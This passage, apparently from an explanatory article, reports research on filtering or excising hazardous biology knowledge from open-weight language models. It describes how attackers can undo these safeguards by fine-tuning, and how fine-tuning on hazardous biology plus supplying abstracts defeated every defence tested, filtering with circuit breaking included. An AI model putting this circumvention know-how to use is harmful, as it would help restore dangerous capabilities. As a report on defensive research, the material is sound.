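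If the developer later finds that the public version can do more than expected, it can't recall the copies people downloaded. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

The main remaining obstacle is having to teach the model the subject again. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much, since anyone with the equipment and expertise for 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP texts and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Genuinely dangerous material might be harder still to assemble, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort put into such data affects the result. REX's excised models offered less protection, since fine-tuning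 on ordinary data restored much of their biology score.

Rathi and Radford think retraining could be useful for closed models. A developer could train a filtered model for the public, then teach a copy the missing subject for approved users. They expect this retraining to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker.

Someone who downloads a model can also fine-tune it and let it look things up. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on hazardous biology and then gave them the abstracts. None of the defences they tested withstood this, not even filtering combined with circuit breaking.
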